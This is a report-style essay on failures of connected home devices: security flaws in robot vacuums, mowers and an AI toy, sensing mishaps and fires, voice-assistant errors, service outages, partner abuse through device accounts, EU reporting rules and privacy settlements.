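Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. Reverse engineering, or reconstructing how a product works without its plans, usually takes specialist knowledge and a lot of patience. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit security flaws.

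The Romo case only partly supports this. Azdoufal writes software for a living, and once he was connected, he did not have to defeat any further protection. But the tool helped with the tedious part of the job, and tedium may have been protecting many badly designed services. An expert is unlikely to spend a week on an obscure brand of vacuum out of curiosity, but if the same work takes a hobbyist one evening, somebody will eventually do it for almost every product on sale.

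Makers can use the same tools on their own servers before launch, with the advantage of having the source code. This should favour the defence for new products from competent companies. It does little for machines whose makers have gone bankrupt or lost interest, because their flaws stay unfixed even when they are easy to find.

Trends in disclosures also become harder to interpret when security flaws are easier to search for. If the number of disclosures doubles in the next two years, home robots may have become less secure, or more people may have started looking for flaws.

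### Remote control of a mower

Yarbo's yard robots weigh about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) and can mow, blow leaves or clear snow, depending on the attachment. In May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could control them remotely. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* reports that he steered one from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge in the United States. According to TechRadar, he also plotted more than 11,000 devices on a map and could read owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations.

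Yarbo built remote access into its robots so that its engineers could diagnose faults, and every robot had the same administrator password. If an owner changed the password, the next update would restore the old one, Information Age reports. The remote access was undocumented, owners could not turn it off in their settings, and it remained after a factory reset, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, the formal disclosure of the remote access flaw.

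If every robot in a fleet has the same password, one leak exposes them all. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a given robot's password leaks in a year, independently of the others. In a fleet of 11,000 with separate passwords, about one robot would be exposed in a year. With a shared password, the chance that the whole fleet is exposed is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>11,000</sup>, or 67%. The real chance is higher, because anyone can buy a Yarbo and examine it for as long as they like.

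A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec, reported related flaws in Yarbo's app and servers. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026) describes login details that were identical in every copy of the app and gave access to messages from the whole fleet. CISA scored this flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. As with DJI, the servers also did not check which robots a user was allowed to access, either for data or for commands.

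An intruder who hijacks a robot vacuum mostly threatens privacy. A Yarbo with its mowing attachment has blades, and someone with administrator access can run any command on the computer that controls the machine. An obstacle sensor might then offer no protection, because the rule that stops the mower when the sensor detects something is usually software, which an administrator can change. A switch that physically cuts power to the blade motor when the machine tips would still work. The safety of a hijacked mower therefore depends on how many of its protections are independent of its software, which tests with a dummy foot do not normally measure.

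Makris first contacted Yarbo on April 12 and published on May 7. The next day, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed the core findings and apologised. Yarbo (2026) acknowledges that its initial response "did not adequately reflect the seriousness of the issues". By then it had temporarily disabled the remote connections and reset the administrator passwords.

Yarbo later reported that it had retired the shared administrator passwords and removed the fixed login details from the app, but was still developing separate credentials for each robot. CISA had warned that removing the details from the app would not be enough. Until the servers checked permission for each device, one stolen login could still give access to the whole fleet. Yarbo promised an automatic update to add this check.

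In the meantime, owners could keep intruders out by disconnecting the robot, but it could not receive the security update while offline. Yarbo told worried owners that they could leave the robot offline without losing their warranty and reconnect it briefly when the update was ready.

### A toy that remembered conversations

Bondu makes a stuffed toy that talks with children using language models. In January 2026, a neighbour who had ordered two of the toys asked the security researcher Joseph Thacker whether they were safe. His friend Joel, also a researcher, soon found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's web-based administration console.

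The login again checked identity but not permission. Google confirmed who the visitor was, but Bondu did not check whether that person worked for Bondu. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that over 50,000 chat logs were exposed. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) reports that the console also showed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, their relatives' names, and the goals their parents had set for them. A visitor could also change the toys' software. A second flaw exposed a child's profile to anyone who supplied the right ID number.

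Bondu had a reason to keep children's profiles and conversation transcripts. Its servers appear to give both to the language model each time a child talks to the toy, so that it can pick up where it left off. Remembering past conversations makes the toy a better companion, whereas a robot vacuum works without them. The company could reduce the risk by keeping a short summary and deleting the transcripts, though the toy would then remember less.

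Bondu had taken other precautions. It deleted audio recordings automatically after a set period, and no one could listen live through a toy's microphone. But its whole team shared customer support, so every employee could see the children's data. Even without the flaw, an outsider could have gotten the data by tricking or bribing one of them.

Bondu responded quickly. Joel emailed the support team at 4:43 on a Saturday afternoon, reached the chief executive through LinkedIn an hour later, and sent him the full report at 6:44. Bondu had taken the console offline by 6:54 and fixed the remaining reported flaws by the next day. It deserves credit, but its job was easier than Yarbo's, since closing one web page takes far less work than replacing the passwords on thousands of mowers.

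Parents had little chance of spotting the problem in advance. The toy's high price and the safety page on its website initially reassured even Thacker. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) notes that Bondu's safety claims covered its 18 months of testing and the toy's behaviour but did not mention security or privacy.

### Possible access and actual spying

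The table compares the five cases. Except for iRobot, repair times run from when the maker was first warned of the problem or found it independently.

| Product | Failed link | Reach | Repair | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRobot test vacuums | Data handling | At least 15 images shared | Contract ended about two years after the images | Labellers shared images |
| Ecovacs vacuums | Device security; route of the takeovers unclear | At least three homes taken over | Bluetooth flaw still open after ten months | Abuse through the speaker |
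| DJI Romo | Online service | About 7,000 vacuums | Main flaw patched in about two weeks | None found |
| Yarbo mowers | Device security and online service | Over 11,000 mowers | First measures within 26 days; separate credentials unfinished | None known |
| Bondu toy | Online service | Over 50,000 chat logs | Console closed in just over two hours | None found |

Azdoufal's experiment showed that one customer could reach thousands of vacuums, but not whether anyone had done so before him. DJI reported that the activity it observed was "primarily related to security researchers' testing" and that it had found no evidence of misuse. The word "primarily" does not rule out other activity, and the lack of evidence is only as informative as the server records. An earlier intruder with a valid token might have looked much like an ordinary customer.

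According to Thacker, Bondu checked the console's access logs and found no unauthorised visitors except the researchers. This assurance is stronger because a log of who opened an administration page is much easier to check than millions of routine messages from vacuums. For Yarbo, CISA stated only that it had received no reports of anyone publicly exploiting the flaws.

The known cases of misuse are probably a biased sample too. Swenson discovered the intruder because the intruder shouted at him through the vacuum's speaker. Someone who wanted to watch a family would have kept the speaker silent, and Swenson might never have noticed.

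Treating the large numbers as counts of victims would be equally wrong. The 7,000 vacuums are an upper limit on how many homes someone could have spied on through that flaw at the time, and the number actually spied on may be zero. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the case as harm that had already occurred. Adding up such entries mixes possible intrusions with real ones.

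Disclosures also cannot show how common flaws are, because researchers choose which products to examine and rarely publish when they find nothing. A planned test of several products gives a better estimate. Two South Korean agencies examined six popular robot vacuums and found serious flaws in three, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. Hackers could remotely turn on the camera of a Dreame model. Models from Narwal and Ecovacs did not properly check users' identities before giving access to photos taken during cleaning.

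Three of the six models had flaws, but six is a tiny sample. If the models were selected at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of flawed models runs from 12% to 88%. All three flawed models were Chinese, but so were four of the six tested, and three models picked at random from the six would all be Chinese one time in five. The test is better evidence that such flaws are common among popular brands than that they are specific to Chinese manufacturers.

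### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Only the maker can normally tell whether anyone has exploited a flaw in its servers, and until recently it could often keep this to itself. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some of what they know. The act covers hardware and software that connects to a network, including the remote services a product needs to function.

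A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes a definition of an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. A severe incident is one that seriously affects the product's security, including the confidentiality of its data.

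The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers submit all of these through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

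The duty also covers products that were on the market before the law, even if the maker no longer supports them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This matters for home robots, which can stay in use after support ends. But the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and manufacturers do not have to search their old products for flaws.

The Act would treat the five cases differently if they happened in the EU today. If Ecovacs had reliable evidence that the intruders had exploited a flaw in its product, it would have 24 hours to send a warning. If it concluded that they had used stolen passwords, it could argue that there was no vulnerability to report, and Ecovacs would make the initial judgement itself. The iRobot leak would probably fall outside the Act, because the labellers had permission to see the images and nobody had breached the vacuum's security. Data protection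 law fits that case better.

The DJI, Yarbo and Bondu flaws are borderline cases. The people who found them were not malicious, so discovery alone would not make them actively exploited vulnerabilities. They might still count as severe incidents, because *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, includes incidents that "could affect" a product's security or the confidentiality of its data. But an exploitable flaw is not necessarily an incident, and lawyers and engineers might well disagree about whether it becomes one when a researcher uses it to gain access.

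From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to design new products securely. This addresses the causes of these cases more directly, since shared passwords and missing permission checks are design decisions. In the meantime, the reporting duties should give authorities a much better idea of how often intruders use such flaws. The public will learn less because the notifications are confidential, although manufacturers must also inform affected users.

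Even the authorities will see only what manufacturers detect. A company that keeps detailed access logs is more likely to discover an intrusion and have to report it than one that keeps poor logs. A lack of notifications may therefore mean that a manufacturer's products are secure, or that it isn't checking for intrusions.

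## Reports from owners and the press

A robot vacuum that spreads dog mess through a house breaks no safety law, sends nobody to hospital and leaks no data. The public hears of such failures only if an owner posts about them, a newspaper reports them or the maker admits them on a help page. These accounts often explain a failure better than a hospital record does, because owners describe their homes and what the machine did there. But editors choose stories that will interest readers, and details change as one outlet copies another.

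### Dark rugs and dog mess

Robot vacuums mistake dark rugs for stairs so often that makers have a standard answer for it. Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* tells owners that they cannot switch off the drop sensors. Ecovacs' *Will my DEEBOT work on dark or black surface?* (2020) also says the sensors cannot be adjusted and warns owners not to block them, presumably because some owners tape over them.

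A pattern can cause odder behaviour than plain black. If the owner sets a robot down in the middle of a pale rug with a wide dark border, the robot may detect a drop on every side and never leave.

Makers have a good reason to accept this. Let *p* be the chance that a weak reading means a real drop, *F* the harm from a fall and *M* the harm from leaving a patch unswept. The robot should turn back when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or *p* > *M*/(*F* + *M*). If a fall is 100 times as bad as a dirty patch, the threshold is 1/101, so the robot should retreat even when the floor is 99% likely to be solid. In a flat without stairs, every retreat is a mistake, and a switch to turn the sensors off would help. But Roborock considers the sensors essential in most homes, and a robot with its sensors off could fall down the stairs if its next owner had a staircase.

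The vacuum makes the opposite error with dog mess, and keeps going when it should stop. In August 2016, Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas, described on Facebook how his puppy had an accident in the living room after the family went to bed. The Roomba started its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m. and tracked the mess all over the house, according to ABC13's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). KitGuru explains that the Roomba was bad at detecting obstacles that don't impede its movement.

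iRobot already knew about the problem. "Quite honestly, we see this a lot," a spokesman told the Guardian, in remarks repeated by Gizmodo. He advised people whose dogs might make a mess not to schedule the vacuum, which meant giving up much of the point of owning one.

iRobot responded with the Roomba j7+, an $849 model with a camera and software trained to recognise pet waste. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports that staff built "many, many thousands" of Play-Doh models to help train it. iRobot also promised a free replacement if the robot failed to avoid pet waste. Under its British terms, the promise lasted a year and covered only solid cat or dog waste. The robot avoids obstacles only if owners keep obstacle detection switched on. The replacement offer suggests that iRobot was confident in the robot, but unlike a published failure rate,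 it doesn't show how often the robot fails.

The camera iRobot added to fix a sensing problem also created a data-handling problem. The j7 photographs obstacles and sends the pictures to the owner for review, according to Consumer Reports. Development versions of the j7 had taken the intimate images that Scale AI's workers shared.

### Heaters, a heat gun and a hob

Robot vacuums have also started fires by moving things that were safe where their owners had left them. The Tokyo Fire Department (2019) described two such fires in flats. In December 2018, an electric heater stood 50 centimetres from a sofa while a vacuum cleaned the room. The resident was downstairs when the fire alarm went off, and came back to find the heater touching the sofa and a fire burning. In February 2019, a vacuum was set to run on a timer in a flat with a heater under a desk. While the resident was out, an office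 worker nearby noticed smoke coming from the window. That fire burned 20 square metres. Nobody was hurt in either fire.

The department then put a heater on a wooden floor and ran a vacuum from the same maker. The vacuum pushed the heater and sometimes turned it, so objects that had been beside or behind the heater could catch fire. It also caught the power cord and dragged the heater by it.

The sensing error is probably much the same as with dog mess. A light heater on a smooth floor may slide before it resists enough to trigger the bumper. The vacuum also can't distinguish a heater, which becomes dangerous when it moves, from a chair. The department told residents to read the manual and unplug heaters before automatic runs. That is sensible, but people have to remember it every time, including when the vacuum starts by itself.

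A fire in Kailua, Hawaii, in April 2024 was far more expensive, causing about $760,000 of damage to a house and its contents. Nobody was home. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HFD says Kailua home fire accidental, linked to robot vacuum*, an investigator concluded that a robot vacuum had knocked a heat gun to the floor, which switched it on. Heat guns blow very hot air for jobs such as stripping paint. It is unclear how a machine at floor level brought the tool down, though it may have caught the cord. Nothing in the account points to a defect in the vacuum, so there would have been no obvious reason for a recall.

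The best-known case occurred in Hinterstoder, Austria, in November 2013. The Register's *Goodbye cruel world* (2013) reports that firefighters found the remains of a robot vacuum on the hotplate of a wood-burning stove. The owner had apparently left it switched off on the worktop next to the stove before going out with his family. A fireman quoted in Business Standard's *Robot kills itself over tedious household chores!* thought the robot had somehow switched itself back on and pushed a cooking pot out of the way.

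Robot vacuums are designed for floors, so a kitchen worktop is an unusual place for one to operate. Its drop sensors might stop it from falling off, but a hotplate level with the worktop has no drop or wall for it to detect, and ordinary vacuums don't measure heat. The pot moved when the robot pushed it, as the Tokyo heaters did.

The reason the robot started is less certain. SlashGear's *Roomba reportedly activates self, parks on hot stove and "dies"* quotes a firefighter who would say only that the owner insisted the robot was off. A vacuum on standby with a scheduled cleaning looks much like one that is off, so the owner may have been sincere but mistaken.

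### A dollhouse and a coin

In the winter of 2016–17, a six-year-old girl in Dallas asked her family's Alexa speaker for a dollhouse, and the family received one costing $170, along with four pounds of cookies. When the San Diego television station CW6 covered the story on January 5, 2017, the presenter, Jim Patton, said he loved the little girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", and speakers in viewers' homes responded to the name. Fortune (2017), citing the station, reported that several of them placed orders. The station based this on complaints from "a handful" of people.

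Snopes, a fact-checking site, looked into the story a month later and could not find any viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse. It tried the girl's question on two Alexa devices, and neither offered to sell anything. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then gave a price and waited for a spoken "yes". Amazon said the broadcast might have activated some speakers but that none had completed an order. Quartz's *Amazon’s Alexa heard her name and tried to order up a ton* (2017) carries a correction to that effect.

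The well-supported part of the story is therefore that the speakers activated unintentionally. They recognized the words correctly, but their software could not distinguish a person giving an order from a television presenter repeating one. The request for confirmation prevented anyone from being charged.

The girl's own purchase is harder to explain. Snopes points to a log in which Alexa told her it couldn't find an answer to her question, but the toy must have arrived, because her family gave it to a children's hospital. She may have asked again in other words and said "yes" when Alexa asked her to confirm. If so, the confirmation step that stopped an order triggered by a television didn't stop a six-year-old, because she could answer the prompt. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, her parents then added a purchase code, which is better protection as long as the child doesn't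 know it.

A more dangerous case occurred in December 2021, when a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. Alexa told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and stepped in.

Alexa had interpreted the request correctly. TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* reports that Alexa sent such requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The search led to an article by Our Community Now, a Colorado website, warning parents about the challenge. The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports that the article called the challenge "stupid" and "disturbing". According to Her.ie (2021), the article's instruction not to attempt it came just after the lines Alexa read out.

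The software matched the word "challenge" and extracted the passage that best described one. It had no step for checking why the page described the stunt or whether a child should hear it. This happened before Amazon rebuilt Alexa on a language model, so it is evidence about search and extraction. It does show that using an accurate source doesn't prevent harm if the system reads out the wrong two sentences.

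Amazon said it had acted swiftly to fix the error. The Independent explains that in such cases the company removes the question from the set that Alexa can answer. This blocks only that question, so a child who asks for a "dare" may still get a bad answer. To fix misunderstandings more broadly, Amazon relied partly on people reviewing a small sample of customers' recordings, which, as with iRobot's pictures, meant sending data from inside the home to strangers.

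### Cold houses and hungry pets

An over-the-air update that Nest sent out in December 2015 caused its thermostats to fail in January 2016. A bug drained the battery until the thermostat shut down, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016). Nick Bilton, a New York Times columnist, had set his to 70°F (21°C) overnight. His crying baby woke him at four in the morning, and the thermometer in the child's room read 64°F (18°C), according to NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprint of his column.

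Most Nest thermostat owners noticed nothing for about two weeks after the update, so a test lasting a few days could easily have missed the bug. The bug was also hard to fix remotely, because a thermostat with a flat battery cannot download an update. 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) reports that Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of users. The others had to follow a nine-step manual procedure.

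The number of homes that went cold is unknown. Bilton wrote of an "untold number", while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, called him one of "a select few". Both could be right, because if a million households had used the thermostat, the remaining 0.5% would have been 5,000 homes in the middle of winter. The fault was an annoyance for Bilton but could do serious harm in other homes. Pipes could freeze in an empty second home, and older or ill people might not tolerate the cold (Fine Homebuilding, 2016).

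Petnet's automatic feeders depended on third-party servers. One went down for about ten hours in July 2016, and Petnet emailed customers to warn of missed meals and ask them to feed their pets by hand. *How an App Glitch Left Pets Without Food* (Farber, 2016) describes the $149 feeder as a way to make sure pets are fed even when their owners are away, but an owner who was away could not follow the advice in the email.

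GearBrain lists further Petnet outages in June 2019 and January 2020, and one in February 2020 that took a week to resolve. Silicon Republic reports that during the February outage, Petnet said feeders would still dispense on schedule even if they appeared to be offline, but some customers disagreed. Techdirt's *PetNet 'Smart' Pet Feeders Go Offline For A Week* reports that emails to the company's support address and its chief executive bounced. In a later outage, a feeder could show the white light that meant "online" when it was offline.

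The false light is arguably worse than the outage, because an owner who knows the feeder has stopped can call a neighbour to feed the animal, which otherwise goes hungry until somebody comes home. Dispensing food at set times needs only a clock, a motor and a stored schedule, so a server failure need not have stopped any meals. Petnet had apparently built something like this, since it told owners that feeders with meals already scheduled should keep dispensing unless the owner had switched them off.

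Smart beds had a similar weakness. On October 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud-computing business cut off the servers of Eight Sleep, which sells mattress covers that heat and cool the sleeper. The app could not reach the servers that relayed its commands, and some owners complained that their beds were too hot or stuck in a raised position. The chief executive apologised, and the company soon let owners control the bed from their phones by Bluetooth during an outage.

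When a company fails, an outage can become permanent. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, with a plan for its Chinese manufacturer, Picea, to take it over. iRobot told customers that it expected no disruption to the app or product support. Without servers, a Roomba would still clean at the press of a button, but its owner would lose remote control and other app features. Families with Moxie, a children's robot, faced a much greater loss because it could not hold a conversation without its maker's servers. A takeover keeps the servers running, but it may also give the new owner control of customers' accounts and the maps of their homes.

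### Partners who control the account

Some people use working devices to watch or control a partner. Nellie Bowles of the New York Times described the practice in *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), drawing on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. The code for another woman's front door changed every day.

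Research on partner abuse suggests that this takes little technical skill. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) draws on a study with 89 participants, including survivors and professionals who work with them. It reports that the abuser is often a "UI-bound adversary", someone with a valid login who uses the same screens and buttons as any other customer.

Ordinary security does not help against an abusive partner, who would pass even the permission check that DJI's servers lacked. The person who installed the thermostat has a genuine account and permission to set the temperature. An instruction to turn off the heating at two in the morning is identical whether the sender wants to save money or to make someone miserable. The thermostat has no record of who is in the bedroom or what they agreed to. If any stage of its operation is at fault, it is the decision stage, because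 the designers treated the account holder's wishes as the household's.

Better designs could help, but most have a drawback. A log of who changed what would let a woman prove that her husband had turned off the heating, but it would also let him see when she came home. Giving every adult equal control protects the one who did not set up the system, until one of them moves out and keeps the login. A reset button on the device helps a victim who still lives there, but an abuser who lives there can press it too. Cutting off an abuser's access may also provoke him. A dial on the wall that always overrides the app is simpler and solves part of the problem for heating, but it does not help with cameras.

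Interviews show how this abuse works but not how common it is, because victims who have found a lawyer or a shelter are a small and unusual group. Other victims may think their thermostat is faulty, and some who suspect a partner will have good reasons not to tell a reporter.

### How a mishap gets into a database

Two public databases make press reports like these searchable. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors attach each one to a numbered incident. Incident 34, about Alexa responding to sounds around it, has 35 reports, and they contradict each other. Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) says in its text that the speakers "tried to order" the toys. Another report claims that the broadcast caused "numerous orders". The record also includes Quartz's corrected version. Someone who opens only one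 report could end up believing a claim that Amazon denied and Snopes could not confirm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor based on news articles. It separates incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, where it could have. In its entry on the DJI Romo, the OECD labels the summary and the reasons for calling the case an incident as AI-generated, and states that the content does not represent its official views. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than a few editors could read. But the monitor cannot recover facts that the articles got wrong or left out, and neither database can include a failure that nobody published.

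Journalists therefore do much of the selecting, and a funny story is much more likely to be picked up. The wire story about the Hinterstoder fire described the vacuum as an "android" that had grown tired of cleaning the same house every day, and the tale of the first robot suicide reached readers in India. Dramatic incidents also spread widely. Tageblatt's *Saugroboter explodiert* (2026), in a regional newspaper from northern Germany, covers a robot vacuum that reportedly exploded in Perth, Australia, and severely burned a young man. The Tokyo heater fires were more useful as a warning because investigators had reproduced the cause, but there was no joke or victim to report. The fire department issued a press release and offered journalists video of its tests.

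A failure is also more likely to get press coverage if the device belongs to a journalist. Nest customers with cold houses had been complaining on the company's forum and on social media, but Sophos (2016) credits Bilton, a columnist whose own house had gone cold, with first bringing the problem to the media's attention.

The number of stories about a failure is roughly the number of times it happens multiplied by the chance that any one case gets published. Suppose one in 10,000 dog-mess accidents gets published, while a vacuum that burns on a hob always does. Ten thousand dog-mess accidents and one hob fire would then look equally common in the press. The chance of publication also falls once readers are familiar with a type of accident. After Newton's post, another smeared carpet was hardly news, so a decline in such stories would be poor evidence that the j7's camera worked.

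## Lawsuits and regulators' orders

Owners and journalists can describe what a device did, but a court can order its maker to hand over internal records. This makes court files some of the best evidence on how often household devices record people by mistake and what companies do with the recordings. They are much poorer evidence on injuries, because almost all the prominent cases concern recordings or children's data. Those failures may dominate because they do the most harm, or because the law makes them easier to sue over.

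Court papers also vary in how much they prove. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) files one when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. Most of the cases below ended in settlements, in which the company pays but no judge or jury decides whether the allegations are true. In a stipulated order, both sides agree on the terms and a judge signs it, which gives it the force of law but does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

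### Children's voices and bedroom cameras

Alexa saves a recording of each spoken request and makes a written transcript. In 2023, the US government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) lets a company keep such recordings only as long as it reasonably needs them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* summarises the complaint, which also alleges that Amazon sometimes failed to delete recordings and location data when users asked.

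According to the FTC, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' recordings for at least a year, and that many of them did not need it. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, about $31 per child profile, and to delete profiles that children had not used for 18 months unless a parent asked to keep them.

The FTC alleged that an employee of Ring, a maker of cameras and doorbells that Amazon bought in 2018, spent several months watching thousands of recordings from women's bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. According to the FTC, Ring could not work out how many other employees had done the same, because it did not monitor who opened which video. The FTC also alleged that hackers used stolen or guessed passwords to get into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some hackers allegedly shouted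 racist slurs at children through the cameras, and one family reportedly received threats of violence and a ransom demand.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments, an average of about $48. Ring also had to delete videos and facial data it obtained before 2018, along with anything it derived from those videos. Having to delete the derived material may matter more than the money, because a company that could keep software trained on the videos would keep most of their value.

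The sums paid are a poor guide to the harm. Amazon paid more than four times as much over Alexa as Ring paid, although strangers threatening children in their bedrooms, as happened in the Ring case, seems much worse than Amazon keeping recordings on a server. Part of the reason is that COPPA, which applied to Alexa, allows the government to seek civil penalties. The FTC based the Ring case on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and it usually cannot seek civil penalties for a first breach of that ban.

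Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robot toys to children aged 6 to 14, paid effectively nothing in its case with the FTC. The FTC alleged that Android users had to turn on location sharing before they could connect the toy. Apitor had built another company's software kit, JPush, into its app, which sent each user's precise location to servers in China. JPush's developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising, and Apitor had not asked parents for consent. Apitor may have requested location access because older versions of Android required it for apps looking for nearby Bluetooth devices, but that would not explain why the data went to a third party.

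A federal court entered a stipulated order imposing a $500,000 penalty on the toy maker Apitor but suspended the payment because the company could not pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025). Apitor will owe the full amount only if it lied about its finances. The order also requires Apitor to delete data it collected without parents' consent and to check that any outside software in its products complies with COPPA.

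### A doll that Germany treated as a spying device

In February 2017, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla as a concealed surveillance device, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. The regulator warned that the doll could transmit a child's conversations without the parents' knowledge, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the maker had not secured the Bluetooth connection.

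Section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act applies to objects that are disguised as something else, or as everyday items, and are therefore especially suitable for listening to people unnoticed. The regulator did not have to show that anyone had spied on a child. Because the test depends heavily on appearance, a smart speaker that looks like a speaker would presumably not be covered, even if it had the same microphone and a less secure connection.

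The law prohibits possession as well as sale, so parents were technically violating it. The regulator asked them to destroy the doll, according to CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*, but did not ask shops for buyers' names and planned no action against families. It later applied the same section to children's smartwatches.

### Speakers that wake by mistake

A voice assistant listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", and starts recording and sending sound to the maker's servers when it detects one. Sometimes it mishears and does this when nobody said the wake word, which the settlement agreement in the Google Assistant case, *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), calls a "False Accept". In this kind of unintended activation, the first link to fail is interpreting. The plaintiffs mostly sued over the next link, data handling,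 alleging that the companies had kept the recordings or shared them with contractors.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over unintended Siri activations. The settlement, approved in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), covers Americans whose private conversations Apple obtained through these activations between September 2014 and December 2024. Most of the eligible devices were phones, watches and computers, so the case is only partly about household devices.

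To claim a share of Apple's $95 million Siri settlement, people had to swear that Siri had activated by mistake during a private conversation. Claimants received about $8 per device, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*. The payments were that large only because most people did not claim. The administrators sent more than 138.5 million emails about the settlement, and an equal split among that many recipients would have been 69 cents each, before lawyers' fees. Payments were due to start around January 23, 2026, after an appeal was dismissed, according to ClaimDepot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*.

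Google denies wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million to settle a privacy lawsuit over Google Assistant, and a judge approved the settlement in October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. People who bought Google's own devices can expect $18 to $56, and people whose conversations Google Assistant recorded by mistake can expect $2 to $10. The lawyers will receive about $22.7 million plus costs.

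Under the settlement, the buyer of a speaker gets several times as much as someone the speaker recorded. This difference reflects the strength of each group's legal position more than what happened to its members. Before the settlement, the court had allowed only the buyers, who could all make much the same argument about the same contract, to sue as a group. The judge had refused to certify a group of people with mistaken recordings.

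Amazon has not settled the main American case over Alexa's mistaken recordings, and a ruling in that case contains the best public figures on how often Alexa makes them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month. It also reports that an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word and gets roughly one decision in a million wrong, and that about 1% of all recordings come from false wakes.

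These figures describe the same failure with different denominators, and they agree well. One error in a million over 2.4 million decisions a month is 2.4 false wakes, or one every 12 or 13 days. If those make up 1% of the device's recordings, it makes about 240 a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a family. Amazon described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare" but avoided calling them "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience one. Both the description and the caution were reasonable, since an error rate of one in a million is excellent but still leaves each household with more than two dozen accidental recordings a year.

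The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' consumer-protection claim. Amazon had told customers when they registered a device that false wakes could occur. The judge was willing to assume that Amazon had misled people for some years about keeping and using the recordings, but Washington law also required the plaintiffs to show that the deception had caused them a loss. They offered no evidence that they had read the documents they called misleading. No employee had reviewed the recordings made of them by mistake, and no plaintiff said they had tried to delete any.

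Three other people can still sue under wiretap laws. Each lived with an Alexa device that somebody else had registered. Amazon wrote its terms to bind everyone who uses the device, but the judge held that using a product another person bought does not make someone a party to the contract. A fourth plaintiff, Michael McNealy, lost because he had authorised his wife to set up the device for both of them. One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, can use Washington's wiretap law only for recordings made before the lawsuit began, because after that she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device. The judge did not limit her federal wiretap claim in this way.

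The judge did not decide whether Amazon broke the wiretap laws. Federal law prohibits only intentional interception, and Amazon argues that a mistake is not intentional. But Amazon sold the speakers knowing that about one recording in 100 would be a mistake. A jury may have to decide whether knowingly selling a device with a predictable error makes the error intentional. The ruling on household members matters whatever the jury decides, because one person usually sets up a smart home that partners, children and guests also spend time in.

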